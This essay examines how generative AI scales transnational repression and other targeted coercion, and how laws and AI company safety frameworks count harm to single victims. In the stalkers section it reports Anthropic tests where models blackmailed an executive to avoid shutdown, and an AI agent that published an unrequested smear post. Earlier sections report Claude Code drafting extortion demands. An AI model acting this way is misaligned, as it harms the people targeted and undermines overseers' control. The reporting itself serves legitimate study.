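Governments practise transnational repression when they intimidate or silence their exiles and diaspora in other countries. The Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto has investigated it for years, mainly by finding spyware on activists' phones. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) analysed Anthropic's cases in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, written for the website Just Security.

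*Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a summary from the anoni.net community, describes four changes that generative AI brings to transnational repression. Models replace some of the linguists, analysts and engineers that this work used to need. They combine information scattered across social media and public records into reports on a person's contacts, politics, location and vulnerabilities. A few staff can supervise the surveillance reports that a system produces every day. The results can support physical surveillance, coercion and the recruitment of informers.

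The fourth change is the least well supported, and the researchers acknowledge in their commentary that Anthropic's report does not show that physical attacks followed. They still value the cases as evidence of how somebody actually used AI, because earlier warnings about AI and exiles were mostly based on what the technology could do.

Pundyk and colleagues want AI companies to treat transnational repression as its own threat category, rather than as propaganda or domestic surveillance. The Syrian case shows why this might help. It combined monitoring, recruitment and a campaign against journalists, so a team looking only for propaganda would have seen a small part of it. The researchers also advise companies to flag accounts that combine social media monitoring, location-finding, and assessments of people's politics and vulnerabilities, instead of searching for words associated with repression.

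A separate category would also make it easier to think about how to warn victims. Google and Apple already tell their own users when a government seems to be attacking them. But the people profiled in Syria may not have used Claude, and Anthropic may have no way to reach them, so the researchers suggest warning whole communities in their own languages. The category's main difficulty is that the same offices often work both at home and abroad. The cluster of accounts that asked about the march in Vancouver also included police tracking petitioners at home. By 8 November, neither Anthropic nor its main American competitors had publicly responded to the proposals.

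### Counting attacks on exiles

Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, keeps the best-known count of transnational repression. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) records 126 new incidents in 2025, bringing the total since 2014 to 1,375. At least 54 governments have tried to silence dissidents abroad. Freedom House added six of them in 2025, including Kenya, Tanzania and Georgia.

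The Council on Foreign Relations' *Democracies Are Scrambling to Respond as Transnational Repression Worsens* calls transnational repression "skyrocketing", but the count doesn't support that. If the 1,249 incidents before 2025 were spread evenly over eleven years, there were about 114 a year, so 2025 was only slightly above average. *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression* (2025), in the *Journal of Democracy*, cites growth in the numbers every year since Freedom House began publishing them in 2021, but those numbers are a running total, which would grow even if there were fewer new incidents each year.

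The count is also weak evidence about AI, because it covers only direct, physical incidents. Detentions (49) and unlawful deportations (48) made up 77% of the 2025 total, and both depend on another government's police or immigration officers. Thailand sent 40 Uyghur men back to China in February after they had spent more than a decade in immigration detention, so nobody needed software to find them. The database would not include a message to an exile that names her mother's street, however much it frightened her.

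Some of the cheapest coercion of exiles uses no AI. A government can ask Interpol, the international police organisation, to circulate a Red Notice, which is a request to locate and arrest somebody. Filing the request costs the government almost nothing, and other countries make the arrest. Interpol has 45 staff to check more than 10,000 notices a year, or about one per person per working day. Freedom House linked 11 of the 2025 incidents to Interpol. Croatia held Aysoltan Niyazova, a Turkmen activist, in 2022 because of a notice, and Polish border guards detained her over the same one in 2025.

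### Blackmail from stolen files

Criminals can also search stolen data for leverage. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes someone who used the coding agent Claude Code to break into the networks of at least 17 organisations, apparently within a month, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The attacker threatened to publish the stolen data rather than lock the victims' computers, as most ransomware does.

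Claude read the stolen financial records, suggested how much to ask for, and wrote a separate demand for each victim. The demands cited each victim's finances and the regulators most likely to punish it, and ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. This applied the FBI's method to organisations. A gang would normally have had to search 17 stolen archives itself for the most damaging contents, which is slow work.

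Claude also proposed extorting individuals whose data was in the files. One plan, which Anthropic reconstructed as an illustration, was to threaten a charity's major donors with publication of their gifts. Anthropic has not reported that the attacker contacted any of these individuals, or whether any organisation paid. But if reading each person's record costs almost nothing, a thief who fails to get half a million dollars from a hospital can try for 500 dollars from each of a thousand patients. The total demanded is the same, and each threat may look too small for the police to investigate.

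### Sexual deepfakes

An extortionist who has no damaging secret about a target can invent one. In April 2018, while the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub was facing abuse for her comments on a rape case, strangers circulated a pornographic video with her face edited onto another woman's body. Others published her phone number. Ayyub wrote afterwards that she had become much more careful about what she posted. The video could have this effect without fooling anyone, because it humiliated her whether or not viewers believed it was real.

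In 2018, making a sexual deepfake of a woman took some skill and many pictures of her. Now an app can do it with one photograph. After users of X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would undress women in pictures, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026. Most of those users probably had no political purpose, but anyone who wants to punish a woman for speaking can use the same tool, and it takes only a few seconds per target.

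Umbach and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2% said that somebody had made or shared fake sexual images of them. The rate seems to be higher for women in public life. UN Women's *Tipping Point* (2025) reports that almost one in four of the more than 640 women journalists, activists and human rights defenders it covered, across 119 countries, had experienced online violence involving AI, such as deepfakes or manipulated content. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the second covers more than sexual images, and women who have been attacked may be more willing to answer a survey about it.

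In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a Washington research group, searched deepfake pornography sites for members of the US Congress. It found 26, of whom 25 were women, about one in six of the women then serving. Men held almost three-quarters of the seats. So a woman considering a career in politics faces a risk that her male rivals mostly do not.

Harrison and Wisniak (2026) report in *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* that in 2025 state-linked actors circulated a deepfake video of Rushan Abbas, who runs the Campaign for Uyghurs in the United States, in an apparent attempt to discredit her. Some targets carry on, as the Northern Irish politician Cara Hunter did when a fake sexual video of her spread on WhatsApp in the weeks before the 2022 election. She won by 14 votes, so the video could easily have cost her the seat.

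### Stalkers, and agents that nobody told to attack

In 2025 a Massachusetts man agreed to plead guilty to cyberstalking a university professor whom he had harassed for years, according to court documents reported by The Guardian. He had used websites that let anyone design a chatbot to make one that impersonated her, and gave it her home address and other personal details. It held sexual conversations with strangers and invited them to her house. He had started harassing her long before he had a chatbot, and had already posed as her online himself. The chatbot let him continue the harassment while he did other things, and it involved other men without their knowledge.

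AI agents have occasionally threatened or smeared people without being told to, though most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email, where they learned that an executive was about to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down, and companies have since replaced those models, so the rate is weak evidence of what current agents do at work. A milder case happened outside the lab in February 2026, when Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain popular plotting software, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent looked into his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Its anonymous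 owner later said that he had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand.

### What people stop doing

The easiest chilling effect to measure comes from surveillance that threatens nobody in particular. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency collected. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles before and after the revelations, over 32 months in all. The articles covered subjects related to terrorism, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", and came from a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security watched for.

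Views of these articles fell by almost 30% after June 2013. They had been rising before then and tended to fall afterwards, which suggests more than a brief scare. Articles that Penney checked on less sensitive subjects did not show the same drop, so a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic is an unlikely explanation. However, the Boston Marathon bombing that April must have sent many people to articles about terrorism, and some of the later fall may just be the end of that interest. Marthews and Tucker, who studied Google searches in eleven countries, also found that people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the American government.

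Reading an encyclopaedia article about car bombs is legal, and nobody had threatened these readers. A personal threat should therefore have a stronger effect on the person who receives it, but researchers have to measure that through interviews rather than page views. Citizen Lab's interviews found that digital threats left exiles afraid and isolated, and led some to censor themselves or withdraw from activism. *Automating Repression Beyond Borders* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) recounts the case of a Yemeni activist who had moved to Belgium after 15 years of public work. Somebody hacked her device and leaked her wedding photographs, in which she wasn't wearing a hijab. After a series of online attacks, she cut back her work, and she remained afraid in Belgium. The photographs were real, and the case involved no AI.

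Threats against relatives may be the most effective kind. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists interviewed 105 Chinese exiles in 23 countries whom the authorities had targeted, and half said that officials in China had interrogated or intimidated their relatives, often within hours of a protest abroad. CIVICUS Lens' *Transnational repression* describes these interviews and also reports that the father of Anna Kwok, an exiled Hong Kong activist, was sentenced to eight months in prison in February under national security laws. In *Response to request for information from the Research Directorate*, Citizen Lab's Dirks, Aljizawi and colleagues (2026) call threats against relatives a specific feature of how China monitors its citizens overseas.

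These interviews can't show how common such intimidation is, because the journalists looked for people who had suffered it. They may also understate its effect, because exiles who gave up politics completely to protect their parents are much harder to find than those still willing to talk to a reporter.

### How much AI has added

Almost every kind of intimidation described here existed before language models. The FBI wrote to King without them. On 1 October 2018 Citizen Lab reported that it had found spyware on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada who had been exchanging messages with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The next day Saudi agents murdered Khashoggi in Istanbul. Citizen Lab's director later discussed the spyware used on Khashoggi's circle in testimony to the Canadian parliament (Deibert 2026, *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression*). Harrison and Wisniak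 consider AI a serious threat to exiles, but they accept that it "did not create transnational repression" and that documented cases are hard to find, and some of the examples in their longer paper are hypothetical.

The best evidence for the sceptics is an operation that OpenAI uncovered. Somebody linked to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit reports on what they called "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. Operators forged documents and, in one instance, posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident in America that her public statements had broken the law (Lyngaas, in *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*). That threat was well fitted to its target, since an exile has particular reason to fear immigration officials. But the campaign used at least hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts,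 so AI had not replaced the labour. When ChatGPT refused to help plan an attack on the reputation of Japan's prime minister, the operators seem to have gone ahead without it.

OpenAI also found that the spread of propaganda posts depended mainly on how popular the accounts posting them were, not on the use of AI. Some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. This is weaker evidence about intimidation, because a threat, unlike propaganda, needs only one reader, and anyone with her phone number can reach her.

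Nobody has shown that AI has increased the number of people whom governments threaten. Anthropic's cases show that AI reduced the work of preparation, Freedom House doesn't count messages, and the interviews with exiles mostly describe methods that worked without AI. How quickly police reached protesters' relatives suggests that China could already find leverage over well-known critics, so AI can add little there. It could add much more against people like the instructor, whom governments would not previously have spent an analyst's day on. These people are also the least likely to appear in a journalist's interviews or a human rights database.

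The case that AI adds harm is stronger when the perpetrator is a private individual than when it is a state. A ministry that buys a language model saves on staff it could have hired, but a stalker or a classmate had no staff to replace. Before AI, few of the people who wanted a convincing sexual fake of a colleague could have made one. The millions of images generated in 11 days can't all have replaced images that people would otherwise have made by hand.

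## What laws and company safety frameworks count today

Few AI rules would require anyone to record what happened to the schoolteacher. Governments and companies wrote most of them to prevent disasters, which they define by casualties or the cost of the damage. The rules that protect a single victim are mainly European bans on particular uses and AI companies' terms for their customers. Many of these rules exempt governments, which are often the most capable coercers.

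### California and New York

In September 2025 California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

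What developers have to look for therefore depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. In the text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or over $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

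- It gives "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The second item covers murder, assault and extortion, the worst forms of targeted coercion, but only when nobody supervises the model. A security service normally supervises its own tools. The size requirement also excludes most private extortion. If the criminal who used Claude Code against 17 organisations had demanded $500,000 from each, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the threshold, and a prosecutor would probably have treated the attacks as 17 separate incidents.

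The definition also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" and information that anyone could get in much the same form without an AI model. The second exclusion makes sense for a bomb recipe that is already in a library. It works poorly when someone uses a model to find a person, because the model may work out an address that is not public from posts that are.

SB 53 counts single victims in one place, its rules for reporting incidents. A developer must file a report if someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or if the developer loses control of a model, and this results in even one death or bodily injury. If a customer uses the model to hurt someone while the developer's systems are working normally, the developer doesn't have to report it unless the harm is catastrophic.

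From January 2027, a state department will review each year only the law's definitions of a frontier model and its developers, not its definition of catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act now works in almost the same way. The version the governor first signed, in December 2025, covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The amendment halved the death threshold, which made the law stricter about disasters but changed nothing for people harmed one at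 a time.

### What the companies track

A frontier safety framework is a company's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This threshold is much higher than the one in California's SB 53, but the harm doesn't have to come from a single incident. The Vietcong's killing of perhaps 50,000 people, about nine a day, would therefore count under OpenAI's definition but not under SB 53.

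OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. New means that the harm was not already possible "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".

Cheap targeting meets some of these criteria. Researchers have measured how well models find people, and a service that can identify a critic for a few dollars couldn't do so at that price before. Cheap targeting mostly fails the severity criterion, because an arrest is not a grave injury and few campaigns kill thousands. It fits the last criterion even less well when the harm is a chilling effect, which builds up over years and might fade if the government changed.

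OpenAI's framework tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The cybersecurity category is closer to diffuse harm than the framework's definition of severe harm suggests. A model reaches the "High" level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and OpenAI says it worries about many more attacks of the kinds that already happen. A falling cost per target works by the same mechanism. OpenAI has not set a similar level for models that remove the bottleneck in finding people.

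OpenAI used to treat persuasion as a risk to test for, but in April 2025 it moved the problem to its terms of service and to monitoring after release (Fortune, 2025). It announced another rewrite of its safety framework in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives two reasons, neither of which concerns coercion: an unreleased model's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, and the hacking ability of OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still had the same three categories.

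OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to meet legal requirements. It adopts SB 53's single-incident condition and $1 billion threshold, but mentions more than 50 "fatalities", while SB 53 also counts serious injuries. The difference may only be shorthand, since OpenAI presents this as one example of a severe harm. The document covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Extortion appears under loss of control, so it counts when a model extorts someone by itself. Harmful manipulation covers influence operations and election interference, but OpenAI has set no risk levels for it and says monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

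Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in effect from 8 July, gives no casualty figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves legal definitions to a separate compliance document. The policy sets thresholds for known and new chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for automated research in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. Of these research fields, Anthropic currently tests only AI research. The policy therefore has no threshold for finding people or steering drones, though Anthropic tested how well its models could do both. It states that Anthropic's Usage Policy deals with other harms.

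Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and, on an exploratory basis, misaligned models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). Harmful manipulation is the closest of these to targeted coercion, but it fits poorly because manipulating someone usually means changing their beliefs without their noticing. An officer who threatens a woman by mentioning the street where her mother lives wants her to notice, and what he tells her may be true.

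The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports an emerging consensus among companies on the risks of weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). That consensus doesn't include surveillance or coercion.

### What the European Union bans

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, bans some uses of AI whatever the number of victims. Since February 2025 it has forbidden companies and public bodies to build face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. It also forbids software that uses only a person's personality or profile to predict whether they will commit a crime, and software that infers political opinions or religion from a person's face or other biometric data. Police may use live face recognition in public places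 only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or a suspect in a serious crime. The largest fines are €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The most recent ban protects individual victims most directly. It covers "nudification" apps, which make fake sexual images of real people, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's announcement that month. It covers a case where a man uses such an app on a colleague's photo, even if she is the only victim. For most other deepfakes, the Act mainly requires labelling, so someone who fakes a video of an activist praising terrorists mainly has to disclose that it is fake.

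Under the EU AI Act, how a tool works can matter more than what it does to people. The Act bans inferring someone's politics from her face but not from her posts, and most of the surveillance tools that Anthropic disrupted seem to use posts. It also distinguishes live face recognition from later searches. In 2025 Hungary let its police use face recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke the Act, but whether it did depended partly on how quickly the system returned a match. The Act treats slower searches as high-risk, which brings duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties, the earliest of them to December 2027.

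The EU AI Act's widest gap is for national security. The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by armies, intelligence services or private contractors. EU governments insisted on this exemption because the EU's treaties leave national security to them. The Act does cover police work, so software that is illegal for a detective to use could fall outside the Act when an intelligence officer uses it.

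### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act also puts duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out how to meet those duties. PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the code in July 2025 and Meta refused to. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) explains that the code requires companies to set clear and measurable limits for each systemic risk they identify.

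Every signatory to the code must assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code's description of manipulation covers personalised targeting only when it is aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions, so it would include targeting a cabinet minister but not a schoolteacher.

Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, privacy and freedom of expression. A company could therefore decide that helping governments find their critics is a systemic risk, set a limit and test for it. OpenAI and Anthropic have not done this in their compliance documents, which both cover the four required risks. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes the company's document as dealing with cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

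The EU sets a much lower bar for reporting incidents that have already happened. Under the Act, a serious incident includes one person's death, serious harm to one person's health, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. Makers of the most capable models must report such incidents. This is probably the strongest duty in these laws and frameworks that could apply to targeted coercion. It is unclear whether the duty covers a system that worked exactly as its user intended, because the Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning", and lawyers could argue that a successful manhunt is neither.

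### Usage policies and the dispute with the Department of War

AI companies deal with most targeted coercion through their usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers from using their models to threaten or harass people, and restrict tracking and profiling. These rules apply even when there is only one victim. Anthropic closed the accounts of the Iranian units and the consultant in Mali under its own rules, not because any law on catastrophic risk required it.

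How well the rules work depends on how much the company can see of what customers do and how willing it is to lose their business. The rules don't bind someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The company can change them whenever it likes and can make exceptions. Anthropic, for example, has allowed selected government agencies to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence.

In early 2026, Anthropic had a dispute with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to nearly everything but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that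 AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

The department replied that it did not intend to do either and that a contractor shouldn't decide which lawful missions the armed forces carry out. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. OpenAI had meanwhile reached its own agreement with the department and said it contained similar limits.

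Both sides had a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a company that can veto surveillance can also veto something the public wants. But limiting the government to lawful uses gives little protection if the laws were written when reading everyone's records would have taken thousands of analysts. Because SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity, a contract was one of the few AI-specific limits on how the government could use Claude, and the government treated that limit as a reason to end the contract.

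Anthropic's two exceptions would still have left out much targeted coercion. They protected only Americans, and an agency that picked out a few thousand activists could argue that its surveillance was targeted rather than mass. The US Constitution forbids officials to punish people for lawful speech, so courts might stop the agency, but only if the activists found out they were being watched.

### Two thousand critics, one at a time

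Suppose a security service has a list of 2,000 accounts that criticise the government, most under false names. A contractor uses an American company's model to build a tool that links each account to a real person, estimates where they live and writes a page about their family and work. Officers deal with eight people a day, so the list takes 250 working days. They question nearly everyone and jail 300. Over the year they kill or seriously injure 60, each in a separate interrogation.

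| Rule | Does it apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | 60 separate incidents, and people direct the model |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | No | Far fewer than thousands killed or gravely injured |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | No | No threshold for finding people |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Probably not | The tool finds people but doesn't manipulate them |
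| EU bans | Only for some methods, and hardly ever for a foreign service | Scraped faces are banned but linked accounts are not |
| EU code of practice | Only if the company chose to add the risk | Not one of the four required risks |
| EU incident reports | Arguably | One death is enough, if the tool's success counts as an incident |
| Usage policies | Yes | They forbid tracking and harassment of individuals |

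The total of 60 exceeds California's threshold of 50 people, but the case still falls outside the law. Even if the officers had caught and beaten all 60 at one meeting, which a lawyer could call a single incident, the law would not cover it. The model's conduct is not on the law's list, because the model gave no help with a weapon of mass destruction, acted under supervision and never escaped control. Lowering the threshold to one person would not change that.

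In California, the company's duty to report would depend, oddly, on how the service got access to the model. If the service had stolen the model's weights and then beaten one critic whom the model found, the company would arguably have to report it within 15 days. If the service paid for a subscription, the company would not have to report anything about any of the 60.

The usage policy applies, but it binds only the customer. The company can close the account, which would stop the tool if the tool depended on the company's servers. Its policy doesn't require it to warn the remaining critics, tell a regulator or publish what happened. Anthropic's threat reports are voluntary, and a company that looked less carefully would find fewer cases to report. Citizen Lab's proposal for a separate category of transnational repression would help exiles on the list more than those still at home.

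The answer changes a little if the service belongs to an EU democracy. Police there would have to avoid the banned methods, and from December 2027 they would probably have to treat the tool as high-risk. An intelligence service that used it only for national security would have no duties under the Act, but would still be subject to national law and human rights courts. Glukhin won his 2023 case against Russia on the rights to privacy and free expression, not on any rule about AI.

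### The case for high thresholds

OpenAI says its high bar is meant to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size. Companies may get only one chance to prevent a pandemic that kills millions. Those deaths can't be undone, whereas a government that wrongly jails 300 people can release them, and a later one can compensate them. People who want strict rules on pathogens also have reason to fear that too broad a framework would take staff away from that work.

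If a company has 100 million users and one in 10,000 uses its model to threaten or stalk somebody in a given year, it would have 10,000 cases to investigate. At one working day each, they would occupy about 45 full-time investigators. A large AI company can afford that many, but a small state office that received such reports from a dozen companies might well miss one about a virus.

A body count also gives a clearer rule, because people can more easily agree on whether 51 people died than on whether a government uses a tool to catch criminals or critics, particularly when the government has made criticism a crime. The rule is still partly unclear, because the law also depends on what counts as one incident, and a year of interrogations from a single list could be one incident or 60.

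The best argument for high thresholds is that other laws already punish assault, blackmail and stalking, so AI rules should fill only the gaps they leave. Some companies want to keep those laws in place. Anthropic has proposed that any federal regime for catastrophic risk should leave other state laws and private lawsuits standing. However, The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a bill the company was circulating in Congress would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. The argument for relying on existing laws often works for private coercion. For example, a Massachusetts man who built a chatbot to impersonate a professor agreed to plead guilty under an ordinary cyberstalking law.

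Those laws fail the 2,000 critics because they depend on a state that is willing to enforce them. The officers who hurt the critics work for the same government as the police who would investigate. Exiles are better protected because their host country can prosecute anyone it catches, but an officer who sends threats from his own capital is hard to catch. Suing the company abroad is slow. Members of Falun Gong sued the American company Cisco in 2011 for allegedly helping to build China's Golden Shield, and in 2026 American courts were still considering whether such a case could go ahead.

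The irreversibility argument is also weaker than it seems, because the dead critics can't be compensated. If Dragu and Lupu are right that better technology eventually makes an authoritarian government more secure in power, there may also be no later government to release the prisoners.

High thresholds are easiest to defend in rules that decide whether a company may release a model or must stop developing it, because no company could stop every time a customer hurt someone. They are much harder to defend in reporting rules. California requires a report when a model that has escaped control injures one person, and the EU requires one when an AI system leads to one death. These requirements may be manageable only because such incidents are rare, but a company that has just closed a security service's account has already done most of the investigation a report would need.

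## How to count diffuse harm and test AI systems for it

California's law and OpenAI's framework both set a casualty threshold, so harm below it does not count, however often it happens. The alternative is to count every victim and then decide whether a large disaster deserves extra weight. Safety engineers have argued about that weight for decades, because they have to compare rare explosions that destroy a neighbourhood with accidents that kill one person at a time.

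### Frequency-number curves

Engineers who assess chemical plants and dams often draw a frequency-number curve, or FN curve, which shows how often accidents kill n or more people for each number n. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, used such curves to set a limit for large industrial sites. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* calls the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if the accident is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

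Dutch regulators use a line that covers accidents of every size. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of a university engineering textbook, gives its general form:

frequency of n or more deaths ≤ C / n^α

C sets the height of the line and α sets how steeply it falls. If α = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer, which engineers call risk-neutral. The Dutch line for industrial sites uses α = 2 and C = 0.001. Accidents that kill at least one person may happen at most once in 1,000 years, and those that kill at least ten at most once in 100,000 years.

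Suppose terrorists in a country kill 1,000 people in one attack every 100 years, while its security service kills 3,000 people a year, one at a time. The country's FN curve begins at about 3,000 events a year with one or more deaths, then drops to 0.01 a year for every threshold from 2 to 1,000 deaths. The curve includes the single killings, which are left out only when a regulator looks at one part of it, as HSE does with its limit for 50 deaths. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance on major accident hazards, quotes a definition of societal risk as "large numbers of people being killed in one go", which excludes all 3,000.

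Engineers partly fill this gap by also limiting each individual's risk. HSE's limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who did not choose the risk. If the country has 10 million people, the killings make the average risk about 1 in 3,300, or three times the limit. But a security service doesn't pick its victims at random. If all 3,000 come from a group of 20,000 activists, each activist has a 15% chance of being killed that year, which is 1,500 times the limit, while almost everyone else is safe. A useful count of targeted coercion therefore has to give the risk within the group the actor targets.

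A limit on individual risk is not enough by itself either. TU Delft's textbook describes a fault that gives each car a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone each year. If the maker sells 1,000 of these cars, the fault kills one person a century. If it sells 10 million, the fault kills 100 people a year, although each car is as safe as before. Similarly, the chance that any one customer uses an AI model to hunt somebody may be tiny, but the total harm still grows with the number of customers.

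All these limits apply to accidents, which are by-products of useful activities. They help compare harms, but they are not tolerable rates of murder.

### How much more a disaster should count

One way to combine the two kinds of killing is to give an event with N victims a weight of N^b, multiply that weight by the number of such events a year, and add up the results. The terrorist attack then scores 0.01 × 1,000^b a year. The single killings score 3,000 a year whatever b is, because 1 to any power is 1.

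| Rule | One attack killing 1,000 every 100 years | 3,000 single killings a year |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 10 | 3,000 |
| b = 1.5 | 316 | 3,000 |
| b = 1.83 | about 3,000 | 3,000 |
| b = 2 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Count only events with 50 or more deaths | 10 | 0 |

At b = 1, where every death counts equally, the killings weigh 300 times as much as the attack. The attack outweighs them only when b exceeds log(300,000) / log(1,000), or about 1.83. At that point each person who dies in the attack counts about 300 times as much as each person the security service shoots alone. At b = 2, which matches the steepness of the Dutch line, each counts 1,000 times as much. Few people would defend that ratio to the victims' families. The fixed threshold is more extreme than these exponents because it gives the killings no weight.

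Catastrophes can matter most even without extra weight. A pandemic that kills 10 million people once in 1,000 years averages 10,000 deaths a year, more than three times the toll of the security service.

Unless b = 1, the total also depends on what counts as one event. With b = 2, the total for the 3,000 killings is 3,000 if a court treats them separately and 9 million if it treats them as a single campaign. We can't use conflict databases to choose between these groupings, because they group events for convenience. ACLED, for example, merges strikes on the same day in the same place.

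The usual argument for a higher b is that society suffers more from one large accident than from many small ones with the same combined death toll. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and two colleagues concluded from several empirical studies that there is too little justification for modeling an accident's impact on society as any function of the number of deaths. This is partly because people treat accidents as signals about the future. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody directly, yet it changed the American nuclear industry far more than most fatal accidents change their industries.

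Slovic's conclusion also applies when b = 1, so even a correct death count doesn't measure the whole impact. This is especially relevant to targeted coercion, which is often meant to send a signal.

The limit lines can also give inconsistent judgments. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) returns to this older objection, and to the argument that regulators would do better to minimise expected harm. For example, a plant whose risk exactly follows the Dutch line at every death toll passes, and it kills about 1.6 people per 1,000 years on average. A plant whose only possible accident kills 100 people once in five million years fails, although its average is about 80 times lower. Adding up expected deaths at b = 1 avoids this inconsistency. If a disaster does extra damage, for instance by overwhelming hospitals, analysts can count that damage directly.

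### What surveillance did to East Germans

Most victims of targeted coercion survive it, so a count of the harm also needs measures of fear, lost work and lost freedom. A good model is *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019), which estimates how much worse off people were, after East Germany had ceased to exist, for having lived in a county with more Stasi informers.

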